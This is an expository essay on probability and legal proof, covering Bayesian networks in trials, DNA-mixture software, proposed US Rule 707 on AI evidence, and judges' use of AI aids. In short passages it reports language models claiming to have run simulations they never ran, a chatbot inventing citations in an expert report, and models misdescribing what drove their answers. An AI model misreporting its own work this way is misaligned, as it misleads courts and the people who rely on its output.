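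A criminal version is harder for defenders of probability. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard, 24 of them kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty. If a court convicts all 25, it knows it has convicted an innocent man. Probabilists answer that any 25 convictions at 96% would include one mistake on average, and that the only difference here is that everyone knows about it. Someone who still refuses to convict must think a verdict should be based on evidence of what the particular prisoner did, as well as being right most of the time.

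The conjunction problem arises because a claimant must prove each element of a claim. Suppose she has to show that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If each is 70% probable and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. She has proved each element on the balance of probabilities, but her claim as a whole is probably false. With four independent elements at 80% each, the chance that all four are true is 41%.

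Part of the answer is that elements are seldom independent. If the driver's carelessness would make it 90% probable that he caused the injury, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Another reply distinguishes how probable a claim is from how much the evidence supports it. Suppose two independent elements each started at 50% and the evidence raised each to 70%. The odds on each element rose by a factor of about 2.3, while the odds on the whole claim rose from 1 to 3 to nearly even, a factor of about 2.9. The evidence therefore supports the whole claim more strongly than it supports either element, but the whole claim is still only 49% probable. A probabilist has to accept either that courts should apply the threshold to the whole claim, which is not how judges usually instruct juries, or that claimants sometimes win when their claims are probably false.

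Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, conclude that legal proof depends on comparing explanations rather than passing a probability threshold. On their theory, called relative plausibility, a civil fact-finder asks which side's account better explains the evidence. In a criminal case, she convicts if there is a plausible account of guilt and no plausible account of innocence. This avoids the conjunction problem because she compares whole accounts, and the defendant's account has several parts too. It also fits how people seem to reason about trials, by building and comparing stories.

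The *Popi M* is a difficult case for Allen and Pardo's theory. The submarine was the better of the two explanations the parties offered, yet the House of Lords refused to accept it. Allen and Pardo can reply that a fact-finder may also consider explanations neither side put forward. But if she must weigh the submarine against all other possible causes taken together, she is close to asking whether it is more probable than not. The theory describes how courts decide better than it explains why the Lords were dissatisfied. If it is right, courts do not ask how probable a whole case is, which is what a network's final probability measures. The likelihood ratio between two stories could still help to compare them.

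### Why the resistance has lasted

In *Bayes and the Law* (2016), Fenton, Neil and Berger blame the slow progress partly on lawyers and partly on Bayesians. They name three main causes: lawyers' misconceptions about Bayes' theorem, too much reliance on the likelihood ratio, and failure to adopt modern methods of calculation. Until the late 1980s nobody had an efficient algorithm for large networks, so experts combining evidence in court had to keep their calculations simple. Fenton, Neil and Berger also describe a persistent belief among some lawyers that probability has no role in the courtroom, and Science News quotes them on "massive cultural barriers" between science and law.

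This explains only some of the refusals. Toulson's remark about past events looks like a misconception, and a network would have met the objection that Derksen ignored dependence. But Prakken, who knows the mathematics and teaches that Bayesian reasoning is valuable, advised the Dutch courts that rejected Alkemade's reports. Software cannot fix a probability that nobody can justify. Fenton, Neil and Berger themselves concede that it is difficult to find well-reported examples of Bayes successfully combining diverse evidence in a real case, which makes it hard for a judge to know whether the method works.

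No Dutch court appears to have accepted a whole-case calculation since. Stevens and Meester wrote in 2021 that judges had set the report aside in every case published on the Dutch judiciary's website. Hampson and van Leeuwen, who modelled a 2025 verdict, count fewer such trials than Meester did, but they also record none in which the court accepted the calculation. Neither count covers other countries.

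Meester worries that repeated rejections will lead lawyers to distrust calculations that do make sense, and he saw the first signs of this in the Netherlands in 2019. In *Redeneren onder onzekerheid in strafzaken* (Meester and Stevens, 2025), he and Stevens try to separate the calculations that make sense from those that don't. The book teaches judges Bayesian reasoning through real cases and without formulas, because Meester and Stevens think numbers usually confuse more than they help.

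### The same objections to AI aids

None of these judgments concerned an AI aid, so applying them to one is an argument by analogy. Some of the objections are weaker in that setting. Jurors would not need to learn Bayes' theorem or use calculators, because the system would do the arithmetic. Toulson's objection to percentages would not apply to a system that writes only in words, although "very likely" expresses a degree of belief just as 90% does.

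The demand for a sound statistical base applies to AI aids as well as to experts. A model that calls shoe-mark evidence "moderately strong" needs a basis for that phrase, even if it gives no number. Redmayne and colleagues warned that without an agreed scale, one expert's "moderate support" would be another's "very strong support". Two language models could differ in the same way, and the same model could give different ratings on different days.

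The objection about disclosure is much stronger against an AI aid. The expert in *R v T* left his calculation out of his report, but it existed, a second expert had checked it, and the Court of Appeal could examine it ratio by ratio. A language model may have no calculation to disclose, and asking it for one afterwards is a poor substitute because, as Naphade found, a model can be wrong about what influenced its answer.

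Prakken's point about expertise is also harder to answer for a language model. Alkemade had to tell the court that he was a climate physicist, and the court could discount his views on the time of death. A language model writes with the same fluency about blood, witnesses and medicine, so a judge can't tell from its style where it is weak. The worry that numbers look objective also applies to confident prose from a machine with no visible stake in the case.

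An AI aid that reads the whole file may also use material that the law excludes. A judge who knows about a defendant's silence or criminal record can try to set it aside, and an appeal court can check whether her written reasons depend on it. If a system's assessment already takes the criminal record into account, the judge cannot subtract its effect. The safest course is to remove such material before the system reads the file.

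A tool that forecasts outcomes from past judgments, like the one in Kazakhstan's courts, comes close to naked statistical evidence. The conviction rate in similar cases would be the same whether or not this defendant committed the crime, just as the company's share of the blue buses would be the same whichever bus hit the victim.

The strength of the Adams objection, that weighing evidence is the jury's task, depends on what the aid does. The objection barely applies to a system that finds every mention of the alibi in a file. It applies much more strongly to a system that proposes a verdict than to the form used at Adams's retrial, because those jurors at least entered their own probabilities. Meester and Stevens go further, and think a close analysis of how judges decide implies keeping AI applications out of the law altogether. Their main reason is that different judges will reasonably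 weigh the same facts differently, and no model fully captures how a person reaches a view. This is a good reason not to let a system weigh the evidence, but a weak reason not to let it search the file.

An aid could also ask each juror for her own probabilities and only do the multiplication. This would respect the jurors' judgement more than proposing a verdict would, but it would be a computer version of the Adams form, so the 1997 ruling would be an obstacle to it in England.

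## How courts admit or exclude computed results

Some courts have refused to hear a probability of guilt but convicted people on other calculations that few lawyers could follow. An expert witness normally presents a computed result to the fact-finder, so whether a court admits it depends on the tests for expert evidence. These tests differ between countries and have changed over the past century. *R v T* shows how strictly an English court can apply them.

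### What an expert has to show

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let James Frye, on trial for murder, call an expert who had given him an early lie-detector test. *Frye v. United States* required that a scientific method be generally accepted in its field. This rule is easy to apply, since the judge only has to find out what the specialists think. But it excludes good methods while they are new and admits bad ones if a whole profession believes in them.

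The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test for federal courts in 1993. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their sons' birth defects, and the trial judge had excluded their experts. The justices told judges to examine an expert's method themselves, asking whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use and whether specialists accept it. Some states, including New York, still use *Frye*.

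Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the fact-finder, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the judiciary amended the rule in 2023 because many courts had let doubtful testimony in and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it. The rule now states that the party offering the expert must first persuade the judge that each requirement is more likely met than not.

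An expert who offered the network for the assault case could answer some of these questions well. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and statisticians accept Bayes's rule. But the judge would also want to know how often such networks assign a high probability of guilt to innocent people, which nobody knows. Finding out would require networks for hundreds of cases in which the truth later emerged by other means.

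England has no equivalent of *Daubert*. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, and in 2014 the senior judges put most of the proposed criteria into a practice direction for the criminal courts. Judges there consider the quality of the expert's data, whether she has explained how safe her inferences are, whether she has allowed for the margin of uncertainty, and whether she has strayed outside her field. The assault network's answer ranged from 8% to 90% as single inputs changed, so an expert who reported only 45% would fail the uncertainty criterion, while reporting the whole range would have told the jury very little.

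### Software for mixed DNA

A DNA profile from one person's blood is simple to read. At each of about twenty places on the genome, a person has two variants, one from each parent, and the laboratory's machine draws a peak for each. A swab from a gun may hold traces from three or four people, whose peaks overlap. Small amounts of DNA can also fail to show up, and the copying process adds small false peaks beside the real ones. Analysts used to interpret these mixtures by eye and often called them inconclusive.

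Two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, now dominate this work in American courts. The Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics makes TrueAllele, and government forensic scientists in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix. Both calculate a likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that the defendant contributed DNA to the mixture with the hypothesis that an unknown person did.

In an invented example, the gun's owner has variants 12 and 14 at one place on the genome, and the machine shows tall peaks at 12 and 14 and a small one at 16. Somebody else must have left the 16. That person's second variant could be hidden under one of the owner's peaks, or it could also be 16. The program weights each possibility by how well it explains the peak heights.

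| Other person's variants | Weight from the peak heights | Share of the population | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 16 | 0.45 | 1% | 0.0045 |
| 14 and 16 | 0.45 | 2% | 0.0090 |
| 16 and 16 | 0.10 | 0.25% | 0.00025 |
| Total | | | 0.01375 |

If the defendant has 12 and 16, the likelihood ratio is 0.45/0.01375, or about 33. If he has 12 and 12, the weight is zero and the program excludes him. Ratios of 33 at ten places on the genome multiply to more than a million billion. The programs can multiply the ratios because people inherit variants at different places almost independently, and the programs correct for the small departures from independence. The prosecutor in *People v. Collins* had no such basis for multiplying his frequencies.

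Real samples allow too many combinations to list, so the programs try them at random. They propose a set of contributors and amounts of DNA, predict the peaks, and favour proposals whose predictions fit the measured peaks. Because of the randomness, two runs on the same sample give slightly different answers.

The weights come from a model of how peaks behave, and the effects of small differences in the model multiply across places. If the heights favoured 14 and 16 more strongly, so that the weights were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the ratio would be about 12 instead of 33. The same change at all ten places would make the final figure about 18,000 times smaller.

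### How the programs earned acceptance

Laboratories can test these programs because they can make mixtures from the DNA of known people. They then check that the program gives high ratios to true contributors and low ones to everybody else. There is also an exact check. Let $H_1$ be "this person contributed" and $H_2$ "this person did not", and average the likelihood ratio over all the results that could arise when $H_2$ is true:

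$$\sum_E P(E\mid H_2)\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}=\sum_E P(E\mid H_1)\le 1$$

Non-contributors have an average likelihood ratio of at most 1, so at most 1 in 1,000 of them can have a ratio of 1,000 or more. If a laboratory tests 100,000 non-contributors and finds 5,000 with ratios above 1,000, the program is overstating the evidence.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the published tests. It found the programs promising but thought the evidence supported them only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It also wanted more studies by scientists with no link to the developers. In 2018 the developers of STRmix published results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. Including so many laboratories made the study broader, but they were all users of the software,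 so it was not independent.

In Daniel Gissantaner's case, police found a gun in a chest, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for his DNA being on it, although his supposed share was only about 7% of the mixture. A federal judge in Michigan excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 2021 after going through the *Daubert* questions. On error rates, the court cited a test in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people whose DNA was known not to be in a mixture.

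That figure is reassuring about exclusion, but it cannot confirm a ratio of 49 million. A laboratory would need hundreds of millions of non-contributors to check such a ratio directly. Tests at lower values make the high values more believable, but they don't measure them.

Two validated programs can reach opposite conclusions from the same DNA. William Thompson's 2023 paper *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* describes a case in which STRmix favoured the view that the defendant was not a contributor, by 24 to 1. TrueAllele favoured the view that he was, by between 1.2 million and 16.7 million to 1, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap to different assumptions about the peaks, different cut-offs for counting a peak as real, and different estimates of how much DNA each person had left. The sample was very small, so this is an extreme case,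 but either figure would have looked precise on its own.

Other critics found faults in the code itself. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland announced that a coding error in STRmix had affected 60 criminal cases. A defence expert who read the code of the New York City medical examiner's own program found a function that dropped some of the data. Valerie Caproni, the federal judge who ordered the city to hand over that code, now sits on the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence.

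### State v. Pickett

New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. The state laboratory could not resolve the mixed DNA on a gun and a ski mask, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to both. Before the admissibility hearing, his lawyers asked to examine the software's source code.

The company treated the code as a trade secret. It offered to let a defence expert inspect it under supervision and take handwritten notes, with liability of $1 million if the material leaked. Mark Perlin, the company's founder, argued that reading the code was pointless because a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read its roughly 170,000 lines. He said the validation studies were the proper evidence. The trial judge refused the defence's request.

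In 2021 the state's Appellate Division reversed that ruling. The judges cited the hidden faults in the other programs and noted that TrueAllele's developers had written much of the research supporting it. They ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, which keeps them from competitors. Without finding TrueAllele unreliable, they held that a defendant must be able to test its reliability, and that the court could not judge it well without the help of the defendant's expert.

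Other courts have disagreed. A California appeals court refused access to the same code in 2015. In 2022, New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction that relied partly on TrueAllele, although the defence never saw the code, finding that general acceptance was enough.

Perlin had a point, because running a program on thousands of known mixtures usually reveals more than reading its code. But a test finds only the errors that its samples trigger, and New York City's program had passed its tests with the hidden function inside. It is sensible to demand both testing and code review, along with a working copy that the defence can run on samples it chooses.

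The code would be much less useful for a language model. It is short, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can read line by line as they would code. A lawyer who won an order like Pickett's would learn more from the instructions given to the model, the documents it received, and a chance to rerun it with one document removed.

### Evidence from a machine without an expert

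In all these cases an expert testified and the other side could question her. Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. A police officer could run a facial recognition program without knowing anything about it and report the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely stops a witness from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

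In August 2025 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, arguing in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often does the work of an expert and should meet the same standard. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. A common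 worry was that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the existing rules already allow that, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence".

Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem already existed. A few told the committee that there was nothing to fix yet and that it should wait to see how AI develops. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence without experts was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted a rule that did not borrow the requirements for human experts. In testimony published for the January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules,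 one witness argued that the committee should define its own standards for machine opinions, even if that took longer.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The new draft keeps the four requirements and presumes that the party offering the evidence will provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice and time to respond.

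The committee's explanatory note gives a useful list of questions to ask about such a system. A judge should consider whether its training data suit the people in the case, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit its output. The judge should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it and whether the opposing party had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless the party offering it can show by validation that the system seldom errs.

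DNA-mixture software could meet most of the criteria on this list, but a language model's opinion on who committed a crime could not, because researchers can't create thousands of crimes with known culprits to test it on. They could test the model on old cases, but they would be comparing its answers with verdicts, some of which are wrong.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI output, with exceptions for reliable kinds of output. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, because the other side cannot question that person. The committee thinks the rule fits AI poorly, since its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin's proposal does not depend on that remedy, because it would exclude the output unless an exception applied, which is a stricter default than the committee's.

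### The October symposium

The committee decided to have technical experts examine the new draft, along with a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that look genuine), before sending the new draft out for comment. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who alleges a deepfake must first produce some evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic.

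The committee scheduled the meeting for October 15, according to the expert-witness directory Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). For the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the opponent can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial once a judge has admitted it without an expert. The new draft does not answer this question, and in its note the committee suggests only that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

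IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI and Meta had warned deepfakes could make it harder for courts to judge recordings. But only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. The committee had cited that survey in May as a reason to wait.

Neither draft has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee goes ahead, a rule could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Ontario has moved faster. A committee there drafted civil court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure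 rules on AI-generated evidence*.

### An expert and his prompts

Existing rules already apply to an expert who uses AI to prepare a report. In 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued 3M, among others, alleging that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. In a $61 million suit, 3M's expert witness had written much of his report with ChatGPT. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) takes its title from one of the instructions given to ChatGPT.

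The homeowners' lawyers said that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, and they questioned the expert about it at trial, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. That share matters less than the expert's instruction to the model, which in effect set the prior probability that 3M was at fault to zero. A jury therefore could not learn from the text whether 3M was to blame, even if every sentence in it was true.

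An expert's choice of documents can matter just as much. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported in December that a federal district judge had held that the prompts an expert's team used to pick documents for her to read were part of the basis for her opinions. Federal procedure therefore required the team to disclose the prompts, but it had not kept a complete record of them. The judge treated selection as part of the reasoning, and the hospital's list of incidents in Lucia de Berk's case should have been treated the same way.

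AI errors can also end a case. A federal judge in Washington State disposed of a nurse's claim against a supplement maker after her key expert submitted a report with false citations from a chatbot, according to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*.

### When the judge asks the machine

The homeowners could challenge ChatGPT's output because the man who used it was a witness. If the judge had asked the same system the same question, the answer would not have been evidence. Nobody would have had to disclose it, and neither side could have cross-examined anyone about it.

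| | DNA-mixture software | Whole-case network from an expert | AI aid that a judge consults privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both sides know about it before the decision? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Does anybody answer questions about it under oath? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does anybody know its error rate? | Yes, for mixtures like those tested | No | Not for the case in hand |
| Who decides whether the fact-finder may use it? | A judge, after hearing both sides | A judge, after hearing both sides | The judge who wants to use it |

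Defenders of judges' private use of AI usually argue that judges have always had private help. A law clerk's memo is not evidence either, and nobody applies *Daubert* to a clerk. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct lets judges consult their staff but forbids them to investigate the facts on their own. An AI aid that finds every mention of an alibi in the file resembles a clerk, but one that gives the judge an estimate of how easily a cut hand leaves blood in a hall is using information from outside the file that the parties had no chance to dispute. The same system can do both in one conversation, and the judge may not notice the change.

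A clerk works for one judge at a time, but if hundreds of judges use the same model, they may share its mistakes, and so may the appeal judges who review their decisions.

Jaitley (2026), with colleagues at Northwestern University, surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 112 replied. About 60% of respondents said they had used AI in their judicial work, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*. One in three permitted its use in chambers, and one in four had no official policy. Judges who used AI in their personal lives were more likely to use it at work, so personal habit seems to matter as much as any policy. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

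Some of the tasks judges give AI are modest, such as drafting jury instructions or procedural histories. One magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges* (2026). Other judges have had problems with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey blamed an intern's use of AI for a flawed opinion and then banned his staff from using it for research and drafting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

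### Guidance for judges and the EU's AI Act

Official guidance mostly relies on judges to monitor their own use of AI. In the United States, the federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025 that lets courts use AI, requires users to check its output, and warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, judges should consider disclosing their use of AI but do not have to.

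The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts the use of AI to summarise long texts but advises against using it for legal research and analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. Under the guidance, they generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a defendant may never learn that AI summarised his evidence.

Canada's Judicial Council told judges in 2024 that they may never delegate their authority to decide. The country's Federal Court has gone further and promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Council's newer guidance, which concerns the evidence that parties bring. In South Korea, a research society of judges published guidelines in February 2025 that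 allow AI as an aid and leave the decision to the judge.

All four leave the decision to a human, but a judge who makes every decision herself can still base her view of the facts on a summary that leaves something out. Whether her checking is enough depends on how well people catch an aid's mistakes.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the system itself, classing as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Similar systems for alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's tool would be too. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not.

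Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, keep automatic logs, and design the systems so that humans can oversee them. A person affected by a decision that relied on such a system may ask for a clear explanation of its role. That explanation would give a defendant something to challenge, which neither the American nor the English guidance does.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of December 2, 2027. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on what its maker intends it for. A court that buys a tool for analysing evidence gets the Act's protection, but a judge who pastes witness statements into a general-purpose chatbot may not be using a high-risk system.

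A judge who has used an AI aid to summarise the evidence need not wait for any of these rules to let the parties respond. Before she decides, she could send both sides the summary and the instructions that produced it. The defence could then point out that the summary omits the neighbour who confirmed the visit. The American Arbitration Association already lets the parties correct its system's summaries.

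## Language models that draft the network

A party can correct an AI aid's summary of the evidence, but not its weighing of the evidence if the system never writes that down. One solution is for a language model to read the case file and draft a Bayesian network, which people correct before ordinary software does the calculation. Both sides can then read and change the diagram and numbers that produce the answer.

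Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly on textbook networks. Nobody appears to have tested the whole process, from a real case file to a final probability.

### Facts and rival explanations

The forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District uses a system called Charlie to extract facts from its reports. If an analyst wants ten attributes from 2,000 reports, Charlie asks 20,000 questions, one for each attribute in each report, as *CHARLIE* explains. For each question, it finds the 25 most relevant passages, and the language model Qwen3-32B answers from them. Each answer goes into a table with a link to its source. If the passages contain no answer, the system is meant to leave the entry blank instead of guessing.

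Charlie has supported four years of annual reports on traffic accidents, each based on about 2,000 documents, and a study of patterns in killings of women. Its developers give no accuracy figures.

The source links let a lawyer check every fact that enters a network, but they don't help with facts that are left out. The developers acknowledge that a blank can mean either that the report contains no answer or that the search missed the passage. In the assault case, missing the neighbour's statement that the defendant had visited would leave the probability that he did it at 45% instead of 15%.

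Extraction on this scale could also supply some of the missing numbers. Taroni and colleagues had data on only 51 deaths for their network on suicide and homicide, while Charlie can turn thousands of reports into one table. But forensic reports record what investigators concluded as well as what they saw, so a frequency taken from them may already reflect the theory the network is supposed to test.

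The hypotheses are harder to get from a file, because the police wrote most of it with one hypothesis in mind. Suppose the defendant mentioned his visit only once, late in an interview, and the language model leaves it out of the draft. The software then calculates a 90% probability that he did it, which is correct for the network as drafted. Dettki and colleagues found that language models tend to treat the causes they have been given as nearly the only ones.

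Software could enforce part of the remedy by blocking calculation until the network includes a statement for unidentified causes. But it can't detect that a particular rival explanation is missing, so the draft should go to the defence before anyone sees a probability calculated from it.

### Drawing the arrows

To draw the network's arrows, a model must work out which evidence bears on which fact. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, tested this on 453 Chinese court cases containing 14,578 pieces of evidence. They arranged each case as a tree in which evidence supports intermediate facts, which in turn support the final conclusion. Paid workers produced the reference trees by correcting a language model's attempts.

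On the 100 test cases, the best system was GPT-4o mini with a set of legal tools. It found 41% of the evidence that belonged with the intermediate facts, but only about 10% of the evidence it attached was right. GPT-4o without the tools found 20%, and about the same share of what it attached was right. All the models tended to attach evidence to a fact whether or not it supported that fact. The models date from about 2024, so current ones may do much better. An evidence tree is also simpler than a network, since it leads to a single conclusion and has no place for the defence's account.

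Models have looked better on textbook networks. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a model's draft into the published diagram. Two of the methods that used only a language model drew the eight-statement "Asia" network, a standard teaching example about lung disease, without a mistake. On "Alarm", a network of 37 statements for monitoring hospital patients, four such methods needed between 36 and 60 corrections. Two of the four did worse than a diagram with no arrows at all, which would need 46 corrections because the published network has 46 arrows.

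Even the perfect scores may partly reflect memory. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that models have probably seen these public networks in training. The tests can also give models background information from sources that wouldn't exist for a new criminal case. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used 26 published networks of 8 to 70 variables, and wrote this information from each network's definition and the publication that justified it.

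In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, models working alone found a very large share of the true arrows on several networks but also added wrong ones. For legal work, adding a wrong arrow is better than missing a true one. Leaving out an arrow treats two things as independent, and if they aren't, the calculation can't correct the error. An unnecessary arrow does no harm if the probabilities in the table stay the same whatever the state of the variable it comes from. But if the model fills the table's extra rows with slightly different guesses, it adds a false dependence.

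The same study concludes that a model's draft is useful as a diagnostic but needs checking against data before anyone accepts it. In the 2025 comparison, combining a language model with data gave the best results on six of nine networks. But a crime happens only once, so there is no set of similar cases for checking the diagram of a whole trial. Checking is more realistic for parts that recur, such as how often fibres pass from one coat to another.

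Even with plenty of data, statistical methods often can't determine which way an arrow should point, because both directions may fit the data equally well. In *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) used an algorithm to look for links between legally relevant terms in case descriptions, and a language model to judge the direction of the links that the algorithm left unclear. A fixed rule forbade arrows from a charge to the facts. The researchers used the resulting diagrams to guide which words a smaller text-classifying model attended to.

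The system had to choose between similar charges, such as fraud and extortion, in a collection of 30,183 Chinese criminal cases. It was right 89.3% of the time, half a percentage point more than a standard text classifier without a diagram. A fairer test of the model's contribution replaced its arrows with the same number of random ones. Accuracy fell in all five groups of charges, which suggests that the model's arrows carried some legal information. But the case descriptions treated the facts as settled, so the system only had to predict how a court would classify the conduct, without deciding whether the defendant had done it.

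### Supplying the probabilities

When a model fills in the tables of a published network, as in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, researchers can compare its answers with the published tables. No such tables exist for a single crime, so the model's number for how easily a cut hand leaves blood in a hall is a guess, and the question "Why 5? Why not 25?" applies to it as much as it did to Dahlman's number.

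The network's tables can't contradict each other, unlike answers that a model gives in separate chats. The network also records each number where an opponent can attack it, and a program can flag any zero for a person to review.

A written reason beside each number would help more. Shen and colleagues had their models state the common-sense generalisation that connects evidence to a fact. They illustrate this with *Rex v. Bywaters and Thompson*, an English murder trial of the 1920s in which Edith Thompson was accused of inciting her younger lover to kill her husband. The evidence showed that the two had written to each other and met in secret. A fact-finder could infer incitement from this by assuming that older women tend to dominate. Few judges would write that assumption down today, but a probability of 0.7 in a table could depend on it without anyone noticing.

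Asking the model for the generalisation behind a number gives the defence something to challenge. But the stated reason may not have produced the number, since models can be wrong about what influenced their answers.

### Calculating, recalculating and explaining

This division of labour completely fixes only the calculation step. Some of the models that Filbry and colleagues tested reported the results of simulations they had never run. A network program gives the same answer to everyone who enters the same tables, and a log can record that it ran.

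Sensitivity analysis also becomes quick to do, and using a language model to draft networks could extend it from the probabilities to the diagram. That would partly answer Meester's objection that another team would have drawn a different Simonshaven network.

A language model could draft twenty networks from the same case file, and a program could calculate the probability of guilt from each. If the results ranged from 20% to 95%, the answer would depend on drafting choices. Close agreement would prove much less, because drafts by one model probably share the same omissions.

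The last step, explaining the result in ordinary English, uses the language model again, as in Keppens's study. The model can still transpose the conditional, or present a ratio about whose blood it is as a ratio about who attacked the victim. A program can check that every figure in the explanation occurs in the network, but the explanation can still misuse a correct figure.

### Networks tested on simulated crimes

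In a real case, nobody can compare the network's answer with the truth. *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by simulating a possible theft. Two simulated people walk around a map of the Grote Markt, the main square in Groningen, the Netherlands. The older one carries a valuable object. The younger one tries to steal it if it seems worth the risk and its owner looks vulnerable, and he succeeds if he gets close enough. Sometimes the owner drops the object instead.

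Four pieces of evidence may turn up: a psychological report suggesting that the younger person could have stolen the object, footage of the two people together, footage of the theft, and the object's absence. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times. For each combination of evidence, they counted how often the object had been stolen, accidentally lost or neither, and compared those shares with the probabilities from four networks.

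They drew the arrows of two networks by hand, using a published method for competing stories. A learning algorithm derived the arrows of the other two from the simulated data. One network in each pair used the exact probabilities from the simulation, and the other used them rounded to the nearest of seven values (0, 1%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 99% and 100%), to imitate an expert who can't estimate probabilities more precisely. The table shows the average distance from the truth, where 0 is a perfect match.

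| Arrows drawn by | Probabilities | Distance, ten combinations that can occur | Distance, all sixteen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Exact | 0.025 | 0.141 |
| Researchers | Rounded | 0.074 | 0.046 |
| Algorithm | Exact | 0.021 | 0.137 |
| Algorithm | Rounded | 0.026 | 0.140 |

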